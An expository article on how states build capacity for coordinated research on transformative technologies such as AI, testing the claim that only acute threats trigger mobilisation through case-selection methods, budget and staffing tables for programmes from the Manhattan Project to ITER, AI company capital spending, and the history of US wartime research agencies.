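# Institutional capacity for coordinated international research on transformative technologies

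## What a coordinated research effort requires, and how the pressure claim can be tested

Institutional capacity for coordinated international research is the ability of several states to commit money, people and working arrangements to a shared research task. It matters most for transformative technologies, whose effects on society could be as large as those of nuclear weapons, electricity or industrialisation. States have done research together in particle physics, fusion, genomics and space, and some researchers and officials now want them to do so in artificial intelligence (AI). A common view is that governments make efforts on this scale only when a threat forces them to. Testing this view requires deciding what counts as an effort, what counts as a threat, and which cases would prove the view wrong.

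*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses economic history to separate the three comparisons in the definition, which differ in kind. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses and many effects on other industries. Nuclear weapons have a narrow use, yet they changed warfare and the relations between great powers. The industrial revolution went further than either and broke the long-run trends in output, health and energy use. On this account, all three brought practically irreversible change, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Governments have to commit money before such change happens, when its irreversibility is much harder to judge.

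### What counts as coordinated research

In coordinated research, the participants commit resources to a shared task and divide the work. In ordinary scientific exchange, scientists read each other's papers and visit each other's laboratories, but each group picks its own questions and has no obligation to the others. Regulation sets rules for what other people build or sell. Arms control limits what states may hold or test, and usually includes some way of checking compliance.

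Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, draw a similar line for AI. They put safety research and the development of advanced systems in one group of functions, and setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips in another. Their proposed research body resembles CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Their proposed standards body resembles the agencies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. (They also count building scientific consensus as a research function. A panel that only reviews published work falls outside the narrower sense used here.)

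Research can still serve arms control. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government might run a project to build artificial general intelligence, cites the experiment as a case of adversaries working together on verification while competing over strategic technology.

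### Money, people and arrangements

A coordinated research effort needs funding that is both large and long-lasting. A laboratory that takes ten years to build needs members who are still contributing in the tenth year. Some will prefer to contribute in kind, providing parts, staff or computing time instead of cash.

People are harder to find at short notice, because a new field has few experts and a new institution mostly has to hire them away from existing ones. Ho and colleagues raise the objection that their own proposed AI safety project may not be worth moving safety researchers out of the leading companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests dual appointments, which would let researchers work on the joint project without leaving their company.

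Arrangements are the rules that govern the money and the people. They must settle who decides, who pays, who owns the results, who may see them and who can leave.

A coordinated research effort needs someone to choose its goal and later drop failing approaches. States can vote on these decisions or delegate them to a director. They can divide the cost by national income, expected use or bargaining, and some insist on fair return, the rule that a country gets back contracts or jobs in proportion to what it pays. They also need to settle who owns the patents, data and, in AI, the trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN but leaves open how it would allocate access to its model.

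A member may own a share of a result that its scientists are not allowed to read, so access to results needs a separate rule. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that joint safety research could spread technology with both military and civilian uses, and calls for information security and limits on membership.

Exit rules determine what a departing member still owes and what knowledge it can take with it. They also affect bargaining before anyone leaves, because a member with a good alternative can press for better terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this to AI, suggesting that if the United States shut its allies out of a national project, they might start a joint project without it. The paper acknowledges that a joint project would struggle to appear credible.

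Governments could work out much of this before an emergency. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), states need to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before an AI system crosses a danger threshold. The paper is about crisis response, not research, but its list is similar to the arrangements, money and people that coordinated research requires.

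Past programmes have taken three basic forms. A crash programme has a fixed goal, a short deadline and managers who put speed before cost, so they can fund several approaches at once and expect some to fail. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

A joint laboratory, such as CERN, is a single research organisation that several states own and pay for. It suits work that depends on equipment too expensive for one member, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument about a large cluster of AI chips.

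In a federated programme such as the Human Genome Project, national teams divide one task and follow common rules, and each country pays for its own team. Governments therefore do not have to send money abroad, but the centre has little power over a team that falls behind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a similar arrangement, in which governments would link existing work on verification technology in Britain, the United States and France.

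These forms can overlap. "Crash" describes how fast a programme moves, while the other two labels describe who owns and pays for it, so several states could in principle run a federated crash programme. One state's success in moving fast is therefore weak evidence that several states can move fast together.

### The pressure claim

The pressure claim is that governments mobilise large research efforts only when they face an acute threat. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) states a version of it for international institutions: "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". As evidence, he lists three examples: the First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

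The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, only an acute threat works, so that the probability of a large mobilisation without pressure is zero:

Pr(mobilisation | no pressure) = 0

In the weak form, a threat makes mobilisation larger and faster, and some efforts happen anyway. If one looks only at whether governments mobilise, the weak form becomes a comparison of two rates:

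Pr(mobilisation | pressure) > Pr(mobilisation | no pressure)

Evidence for the weak form is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong one. In the paper *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) reviewed the role of military research and purchasing in six American industries (aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space). He judged that each would have been "substantially delayed" without that support, which fits only the weak form. According to the abstract of his book of the same title, military procurement is unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technologies again without a major war. That is closer to the strong form, but it covers only one channel in one country.

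*The Politics of Innovation*, by the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, argues that a country's performance in science and technology depends on the balance between external threats and domestic rivalries, a theory he calls "creative insecurity". A threatened country may therefore do nothing if its domestic rivalries are worse. In his *IGL2018 Dinner keynote*, Taylor (2018) reported that higher external threat was associated with higher national innovation rates between 1975 and 1995. Innovation rates are only indirect evidence about decisions to launch a research programme, but the pattern is the kind that the weak form of the pressure claim predicts.

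### Why a list of successes is not a test

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead researchers. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and inferred that labour repression helped growth. Geddes scored repression from 1 to 4 in a broad set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries alone. It accounted for only 7 per cent in the full set, where the slope was slightly negative and slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

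A list of famous research programmes has the same gap, because it omits every threat that produced no programme. It therefore can't show how often threats lead to programmes, which we need to know to test the weak form of the pressure claim. A single large programme without a threat would refute the strong form, but someone who compiles the list from wars and emergencies will miss any such programme. And in a period like the Cold War, when there was always a threat, every programme coincides with one whether or not the threat helped bring it about.

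Methodologists do not all accept Geddes's criticism. Seawright, writing on qualitative methods, reports that other scholars have disputed it and that the field no longer pays it sustained attention. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, finds no consensus on how case selection affects claims about necessary causes, but broad consensus that selecting by outcome biases claims about probabilities. The weak form is a claim about probabilities. A fair test therefore needs cases in all four cells:

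| | Large research mobilisation | No large mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute pressure** | Fits both forms. Example: the Manhattan Project. | Lowers the rate on which the weak form depends. Candidate: US energy research while oil prices rose from 2004 to 2008. |
| **No acute pressure** | Refutes the strong form. Candidates: CERN, the Human Genome Project. | Supplies the baseline for the weak form. Candidate: early electric power in the United States. |

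People tend to forget the right-hand column. The oil entry comes from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009), which found no rise in federal energy research by mid-2009 comparable to the one after the oil crises of the 1970s. The electric power entry comes from Ruttan, who notes that the technology's initial development took place entirely in the private sector. Chesterman's example of climate change also belongs in this column, because fairly clear scientific agreement on the danger has not made action easy.

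Geddes also built a table of this kind, and its later history shows how much the result depends on which version of a claim is tested. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military threats contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires, and counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, one followed by a revolution (Bolivia, defeated in 1935, with a revolution in 1952), and two revolutions without a defeat. She concluded that the evidence cast doubt on Skocpol's claim.

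Sekhon used the same table to compute the two rates. Revolution followed one in eight defeats. For comparison, he counted about 34 periods of 20 years with neither defeat nor revolution, added the two revolutions without defeat, and got a rate of roughly one in 18. The data rule out threat as a necessary condition but are consistent with threat making revolution more likely. They are also very sparse. Sekhon says it is not obvious how to judge whether the difference is statistically significant, and with a limit of 15 years instead of 20, the first rate would drop to zero because Bolivia's revolution came 17 years after its defeat.

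Large research programmes are rare too, so any count of them is fragile in the same way. The entries in the right-hand column should be chosen carefully, because *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) advises researchers to use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Studying a country that had no physicists in 1940, for example, would not help explain why governments do or do not build atomic bombs.

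"Pressure" has to be defined without reference to what the government did next, or the strong form of the claim is true by definition. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the military threat behind the Manhattan Project from the largely economic threat behind energy research and the gradual threat of climate change. An analyst who counts all of these as acute will fill the top row with failures, while one who counts only war will move some mobilisations to the bottom row.

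"Mobilisation" also needs a threshold, and spending figures vary even for well-documented programmes. For Apollo, the American moon-landing programme, the Congressional Research Service gives a peak of 2.2 per cent of federal spending. *Moonshots Are Expensive*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 4.4 per cent. The figures may differ partly because they cover different spending, since Apollo accounted for only $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966.

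Even a well-filled table would not prove that pressure causes mobilisation, because a third factor could explain both. In Sekhon's example, weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions. In research, the third factor is probably strength instead, since rich states with strong laboratories are also the ones with serious rivals. Studying one country as a threat disappears helps with this problem. *Moonshots Are Expensive* says that Congress cut funding for the hard sciences after the Soviet collapse removed the security argument for it. The weak form of the pressure claim predicts such a cut, but the commentary gives no figures for it, and other things in American politics changed in the same years.

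### Pressure from a rival and pressure from a shared hazard

For joint research, the source of the pressure may matter more than its strength. When the pressure comes from a rival state that might get a weapon first, every participant has a reason to hide results. Allies may cooperate more closely, but the programme excludes the rival and may limit what even allies can see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses the Manhattan Project as its extreme case of a closed national project.

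A shared hazard, such as an epidemic or damage to the ozone layer, endangers rival countries together. A remedy that one country finds can help the rest, and countries have less to gain from secrecy. Such a hazard might therefore encourage them to share research across borders, whereas pressure from rivals may discourage it.

The Joint Verification Experiment brought rivals together on a narrow problem where each wanted a reliable answer, even though they were still competing over strategic weapons. But a shared hazard may do little to produce cooperation if the rivalry continues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how a "warning shot", a limited disaster short of catastrophe, would affect a winner-takes-all race to advanced AI. The players revise their view of the danger, but the winner still takes nearly everything, so the incentive to move first barely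 changes. The warning can even speed up the race, depending on how players think their own projects compare with their rivals'. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability. This result comes from assumed incentives rather than observation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a common danger will produce joint research.

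A finding that threats mobilise national research is therefore weak evidence about joint research. The table needs separate entries for national and joint efforts, each marked with whether the pressure came from a rival or a hazard.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence fills all four cells of the table. Budget and staffing records date a mobilisation and measure its size, but they do not reveal the motive. Histories can show what officials knew, what they feared and when they signed. Wartime and emergency histories mostly supply the top row, and the strong form of the claim has to be tested against histories of programmes that began without an emergency. Sekhon values case studies for uncovering mechanisms and unexpected results, and wants statistics alongside them. Statistical studies can compare rates across many countries or fields, but only if the threatened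 and unthreatened ones are otherwise alike, which they rarely are. Political science research on how governments respond to shocks is the most likely place to find crises after which nothing happened.

Formal theory can show what states would do under stated incentives and whether an argument is internally consistent, but not whether it matches the real world. Design studies for an international AI research body set out rules for decisions, funding, ownership, access and withdrawal, but no government has yet put one of these designs into practice. The institutions that governments have set up for AI since 2023 have budgets and staff, but it is too early to say which column of the table they belong in.

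## Budget and staffing records of large research programmes

The table below gives the cost, length and staffing of eight research programmes, ending with Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that paid for COVID-19 vaccines. The cost and GDP figures in the first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service. The other rows use rounded official figures in the currency and price basis each agency chose, so adding up the costs would be meaningless, and even ranking the programmes by cost is risky.

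| Programme | Total cost | Duration | Peak yearly share of GDP | Peak workforce | Paying countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22bn (2008 dollars) | 1942–1946 | 0.4% | About 129,000 | 1, with British and Canadian contributions |
| Apollo | $98bn (2008 dollars) | 1960–1973 | 0.4% | About 411,000 (all of NASA and its contractors) | 1 |
| US energy technology research | $118bn (2008 dollars) | 1974–2008 | 0.1% | No overall count | 1 |
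| Human Genome Project | $2.7bn (1991 dollars, US share only) | 1990–2003 | Below 0.01% of US GDP | No overall count | 6 |
| International Space Station | About €100bn, including ten years of operation | Assembly from 1998, still in use | Not known | No overall count | 15 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 4.6bn Swiss francs (accelerator only) | 1994–2008 | Not known | No separate count; CERN employed about 2,500 | 20 CERN members, plus some non-members |
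| ITER | About €25bn (2024 estimate) | 2006 to full operation, planned for 2039 | Not known | About 1,000 in the central organisation | 7 members, one of them the EU |
| Operation Warp Speed | About $18bn (2020 dollars) | 2020–2021 | Below 0.1% | No overall count | 1 |

The gaps are mostly in the rows for joint programmes, and many of them result from how those programmes were organised. The Human Genome Project was federated, so it didn't need a common account, and the commonly cited figure of $2.7 billion covers only American funding. ITER's members deliver most of the machine as finished parts and record the costs in their own accounts, such as Japan's for a magnet or Europe's for a section of the vacuum vessel. The ITER total, which has grown several times since 2006, is therefore partly a guess at those costs.

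The headcounts also differ in whom they include. The Manhattan Project figure includes construction workers, while the figures for CERN and ITER leave out thousands of scientists and engineers employed by national laboratories, universities and suppliers.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo stand out for their high shares of GDP. Both were crash programmes run by one country against a rival. Operation Warp Speed was also a crash programme run by one country, but its spending stayed below 0.1 per cent of GDP, so a government can act very fast without spending much relative to its economy.

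There is also a problem with the Manhattan row, whose percentages do not fit its peak year. The Congressional Research Service puts the peak in 1946, with spending at 1.0 per cent of federal outlays (the money the government paid out) and 0.4 per cent of GDP. Both figures can be true only if federal outlays were roughly 40 per cent of GDP. They were in 1944 and 1945, but by fiscal year 1946 they had fallen to about a quarter. The true peak was therefore probably a year or two earlier, and 0.4 per cent is a plausible figure for it. Because the wartime budget was so large, the Manhattan Project took a smaller share of federal spending than Apollo did (1.0 against 2.2 per cent) but the same share of GDP.

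### Why Apollo's cost ranges from $98 billion to $300 billion

According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo cost $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, or $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) gives about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing and just over $300 billion for the whole programme. CSIS gives $260 billion. The highest figure is about three times the $97.9 billion figure for the same programme.

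Inflation explains part of the gap. American prices rose by roughly half between 2008 and 2025, so $98 billion in 2008 dollars is about $147 billion in 2025 dollars.

Another part is scope. Pastrone, in *Space Race and the Cost of Industrial Policy*, starts from $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, a third more than the Congressional Research Service does for the same years. Dreier reached the same total in an earlier breakdown for the Planetary Society, an American group that promotes space exploration. He added about $5 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead to the direct cost of spacecraft, rockets and operations. The two adjustments together give:

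$98bn × 1.5 × 1.33 ≈ $195bn

The remaining difference of more than $100 billion is probably due to the choice of price index, or deflator. Neither Dreier nor Pastrone names the index in these two pieces, but the size of the gap suggests one that tracks the cost of aerospace work, such as NASA's own, rather than general prices. Even a small annual difference between the two indexes adds up. If aerospace costs rise three-quarters of a percentage point a year faster than other prices, the gap exceeds 50 per cent after 57 years. Pastrone's final figure is $318 billion in 2023 dollars, which is higher than Dreier's figure in 2025 dollars even though inflation should make it lower. Converted totals for old programmes are evidently accurate to one significant figure at best.

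A general price index estimates what else Americans could have bought with the money, while an aerospace index estimates what the same rockets and engineers would cost now. The aerospace index is more useful for planning a new moon landing. Share of GDP is better than either for measuring how much a country was willing to give up, because it divides 1966 spending by 1966 GDP and needs no index. The share still depends on which projects count as part of Apollo, which may or may not include the 21 robotic missions NASA flew to the moon in seven years to prepare for the astronauts. Dreier puts the cost of those missions at about $12 billion in today's money.

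Scope also explains the two figures for Apollo's share of federal spending. Apollo received $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, which was 2.2 per cent of federal outlays of about $135 billion. NASA as a whole paid out $5.9 billion that year, according to the historical tables of the US Office of Management and Budget, and that was 4.4 per cent. Both percentages are right, but CSIS attaches the agency's share to the moon programme. (The Congressional Research Service's own total for NASA, $4.5 billion, would give only 3.3 per cent. It appears to be the agency's appropriation for research and development, which excluded most salaries and construction. Outlays also include payments on contracts from earlier years.)

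### Where the money and people went

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. *The New World*, Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission and the source of the Congressional Research Service's figures, breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford, Washington, which produced plutonium, cost $390 million. The two sites account for 84 per cent of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research and development cost $70 million, which together make up less than 8 per cent.

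Construction and plant operation also accounted for most of the workforce. Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan*, counts about 129,000 people in June 1944, of whom 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants. It does not count scientists separately. Los Alamos had fewer than 3,000 laboratory staff even in 1945, and many of them were technicians or soldiers. Including the university laboratories would raise the number, but scientists would still be a small minority.

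Apollo spent most of its money on vehicles. The Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion, the command and service modules $3.7 billion and the lunar modules $2.2 billion, in the dollars of the time. Together these make up 63 per cent of the Congressional Research Service's total for the programme. Running the flights cost another $1.6 billion, or about 8 per cent.

Private companies built nearly all of this hardware. NASA's civil service grew from roughly 10,000 people in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, according to Dreier. According to NASA's histories, there were also about 377,000 contractor employees in 1965, or around eleven for every person on the agency's payroll. These numbers cover all of NASA's work, so Apollo's workforce was smaller than the 411,000 in the table. They are also broken down by employer rather than occupation, so they don't show how many people were scientists. The spending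 suggests that engineers and production workers far outnumbered scientists.

Apollo's budget rose tenfold in its first few years, while NASA's staff little more than tripled. NASA used contractors for the additional work, which was possible because the United States already had a large aircraft and missile industry. A group of countries without such an industry could approve the same budget and achieve much less with it.

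Research took less than 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, so doubling research spending would have raised the total by less than 8 per cent. A lack of money therefore probably did not cause the shortage of scientists. A modern programme that spent the same share on research could afford to pay its researchers very well, but higher pay would not quickly increase their number.

### What 0.4 per cent of GDP would mean now

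The peak share for the Manhattan Project and Apollo is a convenient yardstick for a present-day effort. According to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of October 2026, American GDP this year will be $32.64 trillion. The calculation is then:

0.004 × $32.64 trillion ≈ $131 billion

Apollo's most expensive year cost roughly $42 billion after Dreier's inflation adjustment, and a government would need about that much to buy what Apollo bought that year. Spending the same share of the American economy would take $131 billion, about three times as much, because the economy has grown much faster than the price of rockets.

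One plausible coalition, chosen only as an illustration, is Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia. Zakon.kz's *Глобальная экономика* reports the same forecasts for the first five, and Denar.mk's *Ранг-листа на економиите во светот* reports them for South Korea and Australia.

| | GDP in 2026 | 0.4% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.6 trillion | $131bn |
| Seven partners without the United States | $24.7 trillion | $99bn |
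| United States and seven partners | $57.3 trillion | $229bn |
| Whole world | $128 trillion | About $510bn |

If the whole European Union joined instead of only its three largest economies, the partners would have more to spend than the United States. Trading Economics lists the EU's GDP at $21.24 trillion for 2025. Adding Japan, Britain, South Korea and Australia brings the total to about $34.2 trillion, and 0.4 per cent of that is $137 billion. The EU figure is a year older than the others, so these amounts are slightly too low. Allies shut out of a US national project would therefore have the income for one of their own, though they might not agree to spend it together.

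Past joint programmes have spent far less than this yardstick. ITER's seven members have a combined GDP of close to $90 trillion. Spending of €25 billion, spread evenly from 2006 to 2039, is less than €1 billion a year, or about 0.001 per cent of that GDP. The peak year will be higher than the average, and its member governments never treated ITER as a crash programme, but the gap is a factor of several hundred. ITER's accounts are therefore no evidence of how a coalition would handle $229 billion in one year.

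A programme modelled on Apollo would not need peak funding every year. Apollo's average annual cost, not adjusted for inflation, was a little less than half its peak. Funding fell quickly after the initial surge in all three programmes that the Congressional Research Service compared.

### The comparison with AI companies

Four American companies plan to spend far more than any of these sums in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their forecasts for capital spending, meaning purchases of long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. After the October earnings reports the total stood at $720–740 billion:

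| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn |
| Google | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn |

Press reports give similar figures. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* cites the *New York Times* for a figure of more than $720 billion, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites the *Financial Times* for one of up to $740 billion. For the third quarter alone, Fitzgerald gives just over $210 billion and the *Financial Times* $207 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, where Fitzgerald appears to count leased equipment that the newspaper leaves out.

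The planned spending is about 2.2 per cent of American GDP, or five and a half times a 0.4 per cent share, although some of the data centres are abroad. It is more than three times 0.4 per cent of the eight-country coalition's GDP, and it exceeds 0.4 per cent of world output. Fitzgerald expects the total to reach $1 trillion in 2027 unless the AI market slows.

These numbers invite the conclusion that companies have already mobilised for AI on a scale that governments never reached, and without a war. I don't think the comparison supports that. — 

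Most of the money pays for capacity to sell rather than for research. Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business, and its cloud division received $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion spent in the third quarter. The cloud companies rent out computing power for storage and ordinary business software as well as for AI. Meta uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements. The same server may be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and the published accounts do not separate the two uses.

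The spending is also split among four companies' rival programmes. Each company builds its own data centres and keeps its results private, so the total includes a good deal of duplication. A public programme might duplicate work deliberately to test competing approaches, but it could then compare the results and move resources to the best one.

Capital spending excludes most wages and electricity, which the Manhattan Project and Apollo totals include, so in that respect the comparison understates what the companies spend on AI. It also omits other large builders, such as Oracle, which plans $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, and SpaceX, for which Finance.ua reports $88 billion in 2026.

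The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on buildings and equipment, so comparing it with data centres is somewhat fairer than it looks. A public AI programme would probably do the same if advanced research needs very large clusters of chips. But Oak Ridge and Hanford had one customer and one product, while the companies expect customers to pay for their data centres over many years, and investors will lend against that income. Even so, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that they spent more on capital than their operations brought in. A government laboratory would have to rely on taxpayers or public borrowing from the start.

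Google said that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The other 35 per cent went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A public AI laboratory with the same mix would have to replace much of its equipment within six years, so a single large appropriation at the start would not be enough.

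A coalition might also get less for $131 billion than the companies do. At the end of the quarter, Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion for such things as equipment, leases and energy. A coalition that arrived late would have to outbid buyers like this or wait behind them, and its own orders might push prices up further. Meta has already attributed part of an increase in its spending forecast to more expensive components. The deflator problem therefore applies to AI as well, because some of the growth in capital spending reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

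The comparison shows only that a programme spending $131 billion a year would be large but not overwhelming in this market, and that a coalition could not count on outspending the companies. It is little help in estimating what a public programme would need, because a project to study the safety of AI systems might require only a fraction of the compute that the companies use to serve customers.

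### What was spent and what was needed

The accounts of past programmes show what a government spent, but not the least it could have spent. The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work. Both worked, so with hindsight one of them was unnecessary for building a bomb. The accounts list the cost of each site, but they don't show the value of having a second method in case one failed.

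Advance estimates can be a poor guide to what a research programme will cost. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, nearly 15 times as much.

The funding a programme needs also depends on the facilities and industry that already exist. Dreier expects Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the moon, to have cost about $105 billion by a first landing in 2028, a little over a third of Apollo's cost to the same point. NASA now has launch sites, test facilities and a commercial space industry that it lacked in 1961. Artemis has also taken longer, and Dreier thinks lower funding is part of the reason. Because Artemis's cost is still a projection, it can't yet show how much of Apollo's spending was needed to move faster.

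Equal funding does not ensure equal success, and budget records alone would not show the difference. American energy research received an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo, yet observers have generally judged it less successful. The Congressional Research Service points to its several conflicting goals and its reliance on demand from private buyers rather than the government.

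Budget records also tend to omit programmes that ministers discussed and rejected, because these usually have no budget line, staff or final cost. Correcting the records for prices or scope cannot fill this gap. Finding those programmes requires minutes, letters and memoirs.

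## Histories of wartime research programmes, 1939 to 1946

Many letters, minutes and memoirs survive from the research programmes of the Second World War, and historians have used them to trace how fear of an enemy led governments to set up and fund research organisations. The American programmes, which began about eighteen months before the United States entered the war, have the fullest histories.

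### The National Defense Research Committee and OSRD

In June 1940, as France fell to the German army, Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush was an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation in Washington. The presidents of MIT and Harvard supported him, and he had already won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) reports that Roosevelt agreed in less than ten minutes.

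The new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had eight members and no other staff, and its money came from the president's discretionary budget. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that for most Americans the European war was still only a newspaper headline. The people who felt the pressure were a few well-placed people who expected a war. This case therefore counts as "acute pressure" only if an anticipated threat qualifies.

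The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) covered research on weapons but not medicine, and it left development to the armed forces. A year after its creation, Roosevelt (1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in *Executive Order 8807* to fill these gaps. Vannevar Bush became its director and answered to the president alone. The NDRC continued inside OSRD, next to a new Committee on Medical Research, and Congress now supplied the money.

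Roosevelt authorised OSRD to do research at the request of any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. This gave the agency a legal basis for working with the British before the two countries were formally allies.

Bush used his access to the president sparingly, but it helped him against rivals. The Naval Research Laboratory regarded the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush got round it by winning support from other naval offices. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD projects had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. The United States had thus mobilised many of its scientists well before the largest budget increases, which came after the attack.

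### Contracts, overhead and patents

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to do research instead of building its own laboratories. Outside agriculture, the federal government had hardly ever done this. Earlier proposals had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability.

A typical NDRC project began with an idea from OSRD's own specialists, the armed forces or an allied government. The specialists wrote a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors usually started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contract stated a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. It often ran for only six months, on the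 understanding that OSRD would renew it if the work went well.

In the summer of 1940 the NDRC surveyed universities' staff and facilities, then favoured the universities that needed the fewest additions to either. Its leaders expected complaints about concentrating research in so few universities. Gross and Sampat calculate that ten universities received about 61 per cent of OSRD's research spending, and that MIT alone received 23 per cent. A joint programme with a fair-return rule could not have chosen its contractors this way.

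OSRD also reimbursed overhead, a share of the contractor's general running costs, so that an institution would not lose money by taking on war work. Patents caused more trouble because the NDRC at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were being asked to move their best people onto problems close to their own business, and they feared that the government would license the results to their competitors.

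Companies bargained over patent ownership before they would take part, and after long negotiations the NDRC offered them a different clause. It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent royalty-free licence for military use. The government kept ownership where it had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as at MIT, and in most medical research. Contracts on nuclear fission began with the clause that favoured companies, but OSRD changed them to give the government ownership once a bomb looked possible.

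### Radar and the Tizard Mission

In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the British government on air defence, led a mission to Washington with blueprints, data and prototypes. Britain was under air attack and needed American factories. Churchill hesitated, but let Tizard reveal British secrets without first settling what the Americans would give in return.

The most valuable item was the cavity magnetron, which two physicists at Birmingham University had built earlier that year. It produced radio waves about ten centimetres long at far higher power than any American device could. Waves this short allowed an accurate radar set to fit in an aircraft. The NDRC already had a committee on microwaves, but it could make little progress without a powerful source of them.

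Within about two months of Tizard's arrival, the NDRC had opened a laboratory at MIT, months before it finalised a contract with the institute. The NDRC named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. The director, Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, started with about 20 scientists. Ernest Lawrence, who had built the first cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) at Berkeley, advised on recruitment. By January 1941 the staff were testing radar from the roof, and the following month the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes.

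The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. The NDRC rejected a suggestion to divide it among several universities because the parts of a radar system depend on one another and dispersal would have complicated security. It did move the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard.

Production was harder than expected. Companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and researchers from the laboratory there later went to the factory where it was made. Other researchers went to military bases to train operators and work out tactics.

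The exchange with Britain continued throughout the war. The Radiation Laboratory hosted a British liaison officer and ran a branch in Britain, while OSRD kept an office in London. But the laboratory belonged to one government. The Tizard Mission linked two national programmes that each had something the other lacked, without creating a joint laboratory or requiring the governments to negotiate shares of a common budget.

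### Penicillin and the sharing of know-how

Penicillin research also began in Britain. Alexander Fleming reported penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929, and a laboratory at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later purified it. British drug companies could not make enough for human trials during the war, so Florey sought help in the United States in 1941.

An Agriculture Department laboratory knew how to grow mould in quantity, and several drug companies had the staff to develop a manufacturing process. The companies were reluctant because penicillin was already a known substance, so nobody could patent the drug itself, and rivals might benefit from a process that one company had paid to develop.

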